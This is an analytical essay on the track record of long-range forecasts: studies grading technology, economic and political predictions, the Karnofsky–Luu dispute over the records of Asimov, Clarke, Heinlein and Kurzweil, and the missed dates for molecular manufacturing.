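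Open Philanthropy later commissioned the same firm to study only long-range forecasts, which covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, and Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them. The analysts established what had happened for 435, of which 152 (35%) passed the 30% rule. They dropped more than 300 others for lack of time or adequate evidence, and it is unknown how those would have scored.

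Accuracy in this sample did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20, differences well within what chance would produce. Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so the result does not rule out a drop before that point. The 37% success rate for technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead is puzzling, because the same firm, using the same rule, had earlier found 14% at eleven years or more. The most likely reason is the choice of documents, since two NASA documents supplied 34 of the 152 successes.

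Differences between fields were mostly small. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time, natural resources 40%, technology 37%, energy 31%, the environment about 30% and the economy 18%. Mullins concludes that economic forecasts were the least accurate. The data support this when economic forecasts are compared with those for population, natural resources and technology. But there were only 32 energy forecasts and 24 environmental ones, so chance could easily explain why those two fields did better than the economy.

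The differences between methods look larger. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, as well as twelve forecasts that Mullins excluded as outliers.

| Method | Accurate under the 30% rule | Event had happened at all |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 78 (49%) | 52 (67%) |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 36 (42%) | 25 (69%) |
| Models | 41 of 107 (38%) | 63 (59%) |
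| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 128 (31%) | 64 (50%) |
| Asking experts | 10 of 58 (17%) | 19 (33%) |

Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on expert opinion, by a margin that would occur by chance about once in ten thousand tries. They also did better than scenarios, by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a hundred tries. Forecasts based on non-numerical trends also did better than expert opinion. The advantage of numerical trends over models was not statistically significant.

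These tests treat each forecast as independent, but forecasts from the same document share authors and assumptions. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND survey, so the comparison of experts with trends mostly compares that survey with a few other documents. Among the three documents that extended numerical trends, success rates ranged from 20% to 68%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst methods in the table.

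The right-hand column also conflicts with the earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur. In this sample, the events experts predicted had happened least often. This may be due to the subjects of the forecasts, since a growing population will eventually reach almost any predicted size, while a new kind of machine may never exist.

Mullins reports that every method did better than a random guess, which the study puts at 21%. But the test could only show whether a method did significantly *worse* than 21%. Expert opinion scored 17%, a shortfall that chance could explain, and the study counts this as better than a random guess. The other four methods in the table exceed 21% by more than chance would explain, provided that 21% is a sensible benchmark. That benchmark assumes that guesses fall evenly over 36 years and events over 59, and Open Philanthropy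 does not find it convincing.

Both of the firm's studies conclude that forecasts are about as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's sample, this conclusion is based only on the 236 events that had happened. Another 187 had not, and any that happen late are missing from the comparison, so the even split does not rule out optimism among long-range forecasters. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

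### Following up Delphi surveys

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran RAND's 1964 survey using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers before revising their own. Mullins could check 61 of the survey's forecasts and found 10 or 11 successes (the tables differ by one). This poor score has damaged the reputation of expert forecasts more than it should.

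The errors went in both directions. About two-thirds of the events in the expert group had not happened by the time of the check, but those that had happened came an average of six years earlier than forecast. The wording of the forecasts may explain some of these early arrivals. One forecast said that by 1984 soldiers would be using a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. In such cases, the analysts assumed they were misreading the forecast. They rated 46% of the survey's forecasts as needing moderate or heavy interpretation.

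A much smaller follow-up had a better result. In 1981 researchers presented predictions that nine specific developments in mental health care would occur and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct, according to Kott and Perconti. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence of skill. Predicting that a specific development will not occur may also be fairly easy.

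Kott and Perconti also cite validation studies by William Halal, whose forecasts give the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts made ten years ahead, the typical error was between one year early and three years late, much smaller than the five to ten years that Mullins found for most methods. But Halal's studies apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, so the outcomes are also partly estimates.

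### Military technology

Kott and Perconti reached the most favourable verdict on technology forecasts in their own study. They searched for works published in the 1990s that described the weapons of 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book of technical analysis, the findings of an Army project and a military adventure novel. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

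Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, at least four for each forecast. They could rate a forecast entirely true if, by 2020, a technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, or if anyone was selling it or using it operationally, even as an experiment. They could also give partial credit. Most of those who rated the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half marks. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best.

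One study describes the overall accuracy of the forecasts it examined as "quite high". Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, and the difference was statistically strong.

Some features of the study worked against the forecasters. Kott and Perconti removed qualifiers, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a claim that the technology would be available. They also finished in 2018, so technologies forecast for 2020 still had two years to appear. But their rule for success was lenient, because one experimental deployment anywhere in the world was enough. They write that a major weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first use, often after another decade of basic research. Some of the weapons of 2020 must therefore have been in development when the forecasters wrote, which made them easier to predict.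 As Army scientists, Kott and Perconti may also have been inclined to think well of forecasts that help to justify long-term Army research.

The result for information technology is more persuasive because it agrees with Albright's, and with what Fye and colleagues found about computers, even though the judges and rules were different. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three samples cover parts of the same decades, when computing kept getting cheaper. Together they may show only that forecasters who expected this unusually long trend to continue did well.

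### Probabilities up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence on probability forecasts at this range comes from Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which covered world politics, not technology. The project's 25-year questions from 1997 closed in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores.

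Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of 40 border changes and secessions. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.05, where lower is better, and the other forecasters scored 0.08. Someone who knew in advance how many candidates would go nuclear, but not which, could have done no better than 0.10. The specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the candidates that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to the rest.

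Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15 at 25 years, slightly better than the 0.17 a forecaster would get by using only the overall frequency of change. Accuracy on both subjects fell as forecasts extended further into the future, but the errors grew about two and a half times faster for borders.

So some people could make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. The evidence for this is limited, however, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the specialists' advantage depends heavily on having predicted those three changes. The statistical tests use 126 combinations of country and period, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable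 chance of success, and they accept that a skeptic could say this biased the study in the forecasters' favor.

### Whether the hit rates are comparable

Each study used its own definition of success or its own kind of sample, so the results for technology and related fields do not measure the same quantity.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made 33 years ahead | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% |
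| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare, 20 to 29 years ahead | System tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere | "Quite high" |

Two of these studies graded forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Albright's panel judged about 45% of the book's hundred technology forecasts correct, while Mullins's analysts judged 12 of the 32 they could check correct (38%). With only 32 forecasts, a gap of this size could be chance. It could also come from differences in the statements chosen or the grading rule, and the totals alone are not enough to determine which.

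Whether a forecast is judged correct can depend on the rule used, as an example from the RAND survey shows. In 1964 its experts predicted that general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. On a lenient reading, this means that doctors would have vaccines against various bacteria and viruses. They did, so the forecast would be entirely true under Kott and Perconti's rule. On a strict reading, it means one treatment that protects against such diseases in general, which nobody had in 2000, so the forecast is false. Under Mullins's timing rule, the forecast would fail even on the lenient reading. Its horizon was 36 years, so the event had to happen between about 1989 and 2011, but vaccines against individual diseases had been generally available since the early 1900s.

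## The dispute over the records of well-known futurists

Karnofsky and Luu published opposite verdicts on past futurists in 2022. Karnofsky starts with three science-fiction writers, whom he had not picked for their accuracy, who thought a good deal about the future and got a fair share of their predictions right. He adds that much more work has gone into forecasts of advanced AI than those writers put into theirs, and concludes that people should take the AI forecasts seriously.

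Luu disputes both premises. He thinks generous grading inflated the writers' scores, and he found far worse records among futurists on a list compiled by others. He also thinks the research behind AI forecasts uses much the same methods those futurists used, with probabilities added afterwards.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had written about something like advances in AI, had been reasonably thoughtful, and clearly hadn't become famous for being right. He vaguely remembered a "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase, and got Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He had Arb Research use only their nonfiction, to avoid scoring them on the work that had made them famous. His choice may still have favored writers whose predictions held up. Readers of his post suggested that a novelist whose imagined futures soon looked silly might never have joined the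 Big Three, and that Asimov was also well known as a futurist.

In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. It found predictions by reading and by searching for wording typical of predictions, and it hired contractors to help score them. Its scoring sheets record the exact words of each claim, the year the author made it, its target year and its difficulty. Most predictions had no clear target year, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also offered readers $5 for each cell they got it to correct.

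The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead, including those to which Arb assigned a date.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous group | Correct, counting that group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

All three predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, 51% of their predictions about capabilities were right, compared with 35% of their other predictions. Clarke made 325 of the 458 predictions, so these combined figures mostly reflect his record, but the gap appears for each writer separately. This gives some support to the impression that futurists predict technology better than its effects.

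Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. Among the predictions rated 4 or 5, again excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. The scorers knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty, and the description of the top grade includes "prescient", a word people seldom use for failed predictions. Clarke's difficult predictions came true more often than his others (58% compared with 45%). Hindsight would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it with only 24 difficult predictions.

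Karnofsky says he has no numerical benchmark for a good score, so he judged partly by reading the predictions. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke seemed solid but harder to judge. Heinlein seemed bad, since many of his hits were either obvious, such as the absence of time travel, or hard to interpret. Overall, Karnofsky concluded that one could call the three "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

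### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he couldn't choose people whose records suited him. He set aside six, mostly because he could find no predictions of theirs to grade, and examined the other eight. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right (7%). Patrick Dixon, who wrote the business book *Futurewise* in 1998, got 8 of 79 (10%), and the physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read. The other five were too vague or made too few checkable predictions for a meaningful percentage. Luu found no correct predictions among the few he could check from the designer Buckminster Fuller and the physicist Gerard O'Neill.

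His finding that all eight had poor records therefore rests mainly on three people, and one person did the grading. He graded one chapter of Dixon's book in detail and skimmed the rest, where the hit rate seemed no better. Even so, the scores are strikingly low, especially since most of these predictions looked ahead ten or twenty years, while the ones Arb scored looked ahead thirty or more.

Luu grades predictions as written. If a sentence joins two claims with "and", both must be true for the prediction to count as correct. He does not score a statement that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make it false. He marks predictions that were nearly right as wrong. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized computers had arrived.

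Luu's grading of Kurzweil's predictions is not entirely consistent. Kurzweil predicted that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands by 2009. Luu thinks this was false in spirit but counts it as correct because it was technically possible. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts. Luu allows that this may be technically true but marks it wrong because it was not close in spirit. He also chose not to look up a few predictions, about nanotechnology and personal flying vehicles, because he judged the hit rate already too low for them to matter. By his count, crediting Kurzweil with the arguable predictions that Luu left out would give 7 correct out of 62, or 11%.

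A 7% hit rate might be respectable for someone who made only bold predictions, since these fail more often than timid ones. Luu answers that Kurzweil's few hits were not bold. Two of them were that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. Implant use was already growing slowly in 1999 and continued to do so.

### Why Luu rejects the Arb scores

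Karnofsky's percentages leave out every prediction that Arb classed as ambiguous or a near miss. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones but count the near misses as wrong. Even if all 69 excluded predictions were near misses, counting them as wrong would lower the three writers' combined hit rate only from 44% to 37%.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. Arb itself reported that almost none of the predictions were of a technology reaching a stated level by a stated year. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage made up largely of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, and a prediction that people "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity. He would not give credit for either, or for a prediction that an existing trend would grow somewhat stronger. On a strict reading, he would also mark quite a few of Arb's other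 hits wrong.

These objections would probably lower the scores, but it is unclear by how much, because Luu gives examples and no regraded total. He accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still did significantly better than the futurists he reviewed after the near misses are counted.

### What Heinlein meant

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this prediction wrong, even though Sputnik reached orbit eight years later. When a reader objected, Arb's data collector pointed to the surrounding passage, in which a frail, elderly aunt lives on the Moon and wants her family to visit. On this reading, Heinlein was predicting space travel for ordinary people within fifty years, which hadn't happened by 1999.

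Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide "giant radar net", run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. The same reader took the prediction to mean that a central computer would direct the planes. Arb agreed that "correct" was a mistake and proposed "ambiguous", while the reader wanted it marked as a complete miss. Heinlein's later comments support the reader's interpretation. In 1980 he wrote that the fully automated system "ought to be built" and that computers should handle all routine takeoffs and landings.

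Arb's collector and the reader never agreed on a third sentence, in which Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D. It's yours when you pay for it." The collector took this use of C.O.D. (cash on delivery) as a promise of tickets so ordinary that a customer would not have to pay in advance. The reader took it as a conditional forecast that the technology would be available to any society willing to bear a large cost. Heinlein was wrong on the first reading, but on the second it is hard to say what would have refuted him short of a well-funded attempt that failed.

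One such dispute hardly changes a score. If Arb reclassified one of Heinlein's 19 hits as ambiguous, his rate would drop from 32% to 31%. Counting it as a miss would lower the rate to 30%. But a grader's general attitude to the author can change the whole result. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, John C. Wright regraded the predictions for 2000 that another critic, Justin Rye, had dismissed in 1997. According to Wright, Rye found them laughably inaccurate. Wright judges them "both bold and accurate" and excuses the wrong ones as reasonable guesses.

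Old-fashioned wording can also bias a grader against a claim. Leech, who runs Arb, writes that he very often smirked at a claim before realising it had come true under a different name. A hastier grader would have marked some of those claims wrong.

### Six grades for Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the one person whom both Karnofsky and Luu assess, and his grades vary more than anyone else's.

| Grader | Predictions | Share judged right |
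|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of grades true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% of grades true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% of grades true or weakly true |
| The same 34, as Luu averages their grades | 105 for 2019 | 3% true |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil reaches 86% partly by reading his own words broadly. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He counts this as correct because people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins, and because he considers any computerised device that serves one person a personal computer. He also allows for lateness, arguing that his book made predictions for decades rather than single years.

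The facts behind some predictions are hardly in dispute. Kurzweil defends his forecast of translating telephones by pointing out that by December 2009 speech-translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. Luu marks a similar forecast wrong because translation of this kind was "basically hopeless" in 2010. Both can be right about the apps, since people could buy them even if they worked badly.

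Luu's strictness also has a drawback, which is clearest in a prediction about AI. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. (Neural nets are programs that learn from examples, and today's AI systems are built from them; genetic algorithms imitate natural selection.) Luu marks the prediction wrong because the "and" requires both parts to be true, and the part about genetic algorithms was not. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* concedes that error but thinks most people in 1999 would have dismissed the whole idea. Someone trying to foresee AI in 1999 would have learned more from this half-right prediction than from the one about cochlear implants.

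The grades that Armstrong's volunteers gave for 2009 were roughly even, but Luu points out that this evidence is thin. He counts 506 grades, about three for each prediction, and says that one person graded all 172 predictions, another graded 68% of them, and nobody else graded even half. If so, two people supplied more than half of the grades. Armstrong checked whether the busiest volunteers had skewed the result. He gave each volunteer equal weight and found very little difference.

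Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded all 105 predictions. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the grades were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. These predictions looked twice as far ahead as the earlier ones, but their subjects may also have affected the results. Kurzweil expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake them for someone in the room, and touch simulators that were "widely available and fully convincing". Slow progress in virtual reality would make several predictions like these false.

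Luu objects that these are percentages of grades, not predictions. He averaged the grades for each prediction on Armstrong's scale, where 1 is true and 5 is false. Only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true", and he suggests that Kurzweil's real accuracy for 2019 was perhaps 3%. Luu is right that the 12% is not a hit rate, but his 3% is not a fair replacement, because averaging pulls every prediction on which the volunteers disagree towards the middle. If three-quarters of them call something true and the rest call it false, the average is 2, which means "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share of failures, since 52% of the grades were "false" but only 32 predictions (30%) average out as "false".

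Much of the gap between Luu's scores and the volunteers' probably comes from how they graded sentences with several parts. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be basically right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%, whereas Armstrong had put it above 50%.

### From the scores to forecasts of AI

Little of the dispute is about facts. Everyone involved agrees, for example, that nobody has retired to the Moon and that most people still type. The graders sometimes disagree about how widespread or how good a device was in 2009, but this could hardly explain scores ranging from 7% to 86% for one man's predictions. Most of that range comes from how graders decide what "common" means, how late a technology can arrive and still count, and whether a partly correct sentence earns any credit.

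The gap between the records of Karnofsky's writers and Luu's futurists is partly real, because they are different people who made different kinds of predictions. Nobody has graded both groups by the same rule, so the gap's true size is unknown. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He writes that Kurzweil will look prescient but early if AI transforms the world this century, and quite far off if it doesn't. This makes Kurzweil's record hard to use as evidence about AI, because its final grade depends partly on whether that transformation happens.

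Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't require a high score, because he says AI forecasts are worth taking seriously if they might be as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. On Arb's difficult predictions, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Heinlein 6%, so someone who thought the two equally apt comparisons would initially give an AI forecast about a 27% chance of being right. Using Luu's figure for Kurzweil instead would give 7%. Many people would prepare for a 7% chance of something that could transform the world, so the choice between these figures matters more for how confident to be in the forecasts than for whether to pay attention to them.

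Luu began the project because people were choosing their work according to predictions about the next ten to fifty years, and he wanted to know which methods deserved trust. He concluded that people predict badly on subjects they don't understand and may do decently with deep expertise. He did not conclude that planning decades ahead is pointless. His evidence for expertise is weaker than his evidence against futurists. He chose the accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, but most of them looked only five to ten years ahead. Microsoft's leaders described the future of the internet very well in memos from the 1990s, but they gave no dates that anyone could score. Steve Ballmer, who later ran the company, had equally good information but said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant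 market share.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the work behind current AI forecasts makes them better. Karnofsky cites surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, reports that took Open Philanthropy staff thousands of hours, and training in how to state probabilities. Luu replies that such effort can make a guess look like a finding. His example is an Open Philanthropy model of when transformative AI, or AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. According to Luu, the model's probability ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much computing power a dollar buys after 2025, and someone without deep expertise in computer hardware made up that input. A forecast that depends on one quantity can still be sound if that quantity is predictable, so the strength of this objection depends on how hard it is to predict the price of computing.

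Luu would find it plausible if someone said, on intuition alone, that there was a 10%, 50% or 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, but he rejects the idea that the model should make anyone more confident in the number.

The older record doesn't settle whether extra effort helps. Kahn and Wiener were professionals, but their hit rate of about 45% was almost the same as the rate Asimov and Clarke achieved with casual remarks. The comparison is loose because the lists and the graders were different. Karnofsky takes the 45% figure as a sign that forecasters can be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. Training in probabilities could correct the overconfidence without raising the hit rate.

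## Forecasts of molecular manufacturing and why they missed

For about thirty years, engineers and futurists predicted when machines would be able to build things molecule by molecule. No such machine exists, so every predicted date that has passed was too early. The forecasters left fairly full accounts of why they expected the technology, and their critics of why they doubted it, so it is possible to examine why the forecasts were wrong as well as how often.

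### The dates

Later readers often report that *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers within thirty years, which would mean by 2016. But in the first chapter, Drexler asks how far off the ability to build with designed proteins is and answers that "much work remains to be done", without naming a year. In a review for the magazine *Technology Review*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986) gave Drexler's figure as "under fifty years" and agreed with it. His reading deserves some weight because he was writing in the year the book came out, before anyone had a missed deadline to condemn or excuse. If he read Drexler correctly, the deadline is 2036, which has not yet passed.

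Drexler gave a shorter figure in June 1992, when Senator Al Gore questioned him at a hearing. Gore asked what advances he would expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual reply, that fifteen years "would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications".

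Accounts of the hearing soon left out the condition and the disclaimer. *It's a Small, Small World*, a Reason magazine article about the hearing, quotes the answer correctly but mentions neither. It then describes a country without disease, poverty or physical labour and adds that "all of it would happen in 15 years".

The following year Ralph Merkle, who was designing a molecular robot arm with Drexler, told Platt (1993, *Nanotech*) that there could be real results in maybe twenty years if people made the right decisions. Platt also interviewed Mark Voelker, a graduate student who had built a microscope with two probe tips. Voelker believed researchers might be building three-dimensional structures from stacked single-molecule layers before 2000.

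Drexler made his clearest forecast of the period in 1994. According to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, he said that people worried about a competitor getting the technology first should plan on ten years, while people counting on its benefits should plan on twenty. He called both figures conservative. The ten-year figure marks when arrival was likely enough to guard against, and the twenty-year figure marks when he thought it reasonably safe to expect, so neither is a median date. The twenty-year miss is more damaging because he was more confident that the technology would have arrived by then.

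| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date given or implied | Years overdue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler, as later readers report | 2016 | 10 |
| 1986 | Drexler, as Moravec read him | 2036 | Not yet due |
| 1992 | Drexler, "would not be surprising" | 2007 | 19 |
| 1993 | Merkle, "maybe" | 2013 | 13 |
| 1994 | Drexler, for planning | 2004 and 2014 | 22 and 12 |
| 1995 | Five researchers in Wired | 2011 on average | 15 |
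| 2003 | Phoenix | 2013 at the earliest, 2033 with confidence | Not yet due |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, most likely year | 2025 | 1 |
| 2013 | James Burke | 2042, in every home | Not yet due |

The entries describe different machines. The early forecasts were mostly about assemblers. Foresight Institute's *Part I* recounts that Drexler's goal later changed from swarms of cooperating assemblers to a desktop apparatus about the size of a microwave oven. Kurzweil expected manufacturing based on nanotechnology to be in widespread use by the late 2020s. Burke, a British historian of science, imagined kits for a "nano-fabricator" going out worldwide in 2040. Each machine would be able to copy itself, so everyone would own one by 2042.

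In 2018, the Foresight Institute asked whether the technology always appears to be about twenty years away. The table gives this idea some support. If Merkle's 1993 estimate of twenty years had been right, only eight would have remained in 2005, but Kurzweil then estimated twenty again. These were different people, so no single forecaster kept moving the date. But nobody in the group seems to have lengthened their estimate much because earlier ones were failing. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that ten years might be enough, given money and agreement on a route.

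### Five dates in Wired and seven futurists

In 1995, Wired printed a table in which five researchers each predicted the year the molecular assembler would arrive. They were the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, Drexler, and Smalley.

The assembler still doesn't exist, so nobody can compute a final timing error for these forecasts, but each error is at least the number of years since the forecast date. The last column applies the 30% rule from the Mullins study.

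| Researcher | Date for an assembler | Minimum timing error in 2026 | Last year in which it could pass the 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 26 years | 2001 |
| Birge | 2005 | 21 years | 2008 |
| Hall | 2010 | 16 years | 2014 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 11 years | 2021 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 1 year | 2034 |

The average predicted date was 2011, so the average error is already at least fifteen years and will grow by a year every year until someone builds the machine. If that happens in 2050, the average error will be 39 years. Brenner's date has passed, but he could still count as right under the 30% rule.

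Wired described the device loosely, so the five forecasters may have had different things in mind. Someone picturing a laboratory tool that puts single molecules in place would reasonably give an earlier date than someone picturing a machine that makes consumer goods. This could explain part of the 25-year spread in their dates.

Smalley gave the earliest date of the five, though he later argued that assemblers were impossible. He may also have expected an assembler within five years because he had something more modest in mind than a universal factory. In 1993, according to Reason, he was calling himself a fan of Drexler and giving copies of Drexler's books to the governors of Rice University. His own hope was to use carbon nanotubes as long thin "nanofingers", and he said the big breakthrough would be to oppose two of them like chopsticks and pick something up.

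Drexler also contributed to a second set of forecasts, made in 1995 by seven members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, who gave their best estimates for such things as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, announced a retrospective on these predictions. According to a reader's summary of it, Drexler came last, having predicted complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. If that summary is accurate, travel time alone made the last prediction hopeless, since a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than forty years to reach the nearest star.

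The ranking deserves some caution because, for an event that has not happened, it gives the best score to whoever predicted the latest date. Someone who said 2300 would rank first without showing any insight. The evaluation also came about three years before the predictions fell due. Neither point makes Drexler's dates more accurate, and readers have since cited those dates as a reason to distrust his writing on AI.

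### What exists and what is missing

Researchers can now perform several of the tasks a molecular factory would require, though separately and with different materials. They can place single atoms with the sharp tip of a scanning-probe microscope. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023), an overview from a venture investor, describes a 2003 experiment in which such a tip made and broke covalent bonds in a layer of silicon. This went beyond IBM's xenon letters, because covalent bonds are strong enough to hold a solid object together.

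Chemists have also made small molecular machines. Jean-Pierre Sauvage linked two ring-shaped molecules in 1983, Fraser Stoddart put a ring on a molecular axle in 1991, and Bernard Feringa made a rotor that spins continually in one direction in 1999. They shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other researchers use DNA origami to make strands of DNA fold themselves into chosen three-dimensional shapes.

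Protein design has advanced the most. In 1986 Drexler wrote that even the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict protein structures with high accuracy, and other AI systems now design new proteins for particular tasks. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was for work on both prediction and design. Contrary Research reports that designed enzymes have in a few cases been more efficient than natural ones.

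None of this amounts to a factory, partly because of the number of machines one would need. *Nanosystems* proposes devices that each perform at least a million operations a second and together assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, then

devices needed = 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁵

or five million billion. A single device working at that speed would take more than a trillion years.

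Nobody could build so many devices one at a time, so in most versions of the idea the machinery copies itself. Starting from one device, 53 doublings would be enough. At the doubling time given in *Nanosystems*, under 10,000 seconds, they would take about six days. The plan therefore depends on a first device that can copy itself, and nobody has built one.

No one has a reliable way to make molecular parts work together as a system. The best molecular machine known is the ribosome, which builds proteins inside cells. It works in water, where surrounding molecules constantly knock it about. A factory that has to repeat the same motion accurately would need to hold its parts in place, and Contrary Research notes that nobody has yet designed a way to do this at that scale. In 2022 Drexler said the field was still building tools to build the tools that would build the tools it needs.

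### The chemistry may be harder than Drexler argued

Smalley made the best-known case that assemblers cannot work. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that fingers of any kind would fail, though eight years earlier he had hoped for opposed nanofingers. He reasoned that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would need several arms, because it would have to control several neighbouring atoms as well as the one it was adding. But the arms are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, in which an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and not come off.

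Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without gripping individual atoms. His machines would likewise bring a reactive molecule to the right place and let it bond there. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that a machine modelled on them could make only the kinds of material that living things make, and so not steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes. Smalley's last objection was that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

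Drexler's first reply seems right, because Smalley had attacked a design that was not his. The phrase "universal assembler" invited the attack, but according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, it occurs only in a section heading in *Engines of Creation*. The same book says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Smalley's final objection is harder to dismiss. The silicon experiment shows that mechanical force can make a chosen bond in at least one material, so he was wrong if he meant that it never works. Whether it works for enough reactions, quickly and accurately enough, remains unknown. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled the matter.

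Official reviews did not settle the question either. Britain's Royal Society, in a report that gave the subject only two pages, said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. At Congress's request, the US National Research Council looked more closely in 2006. Its committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them, because it thought nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the abstract models to laboratory results.

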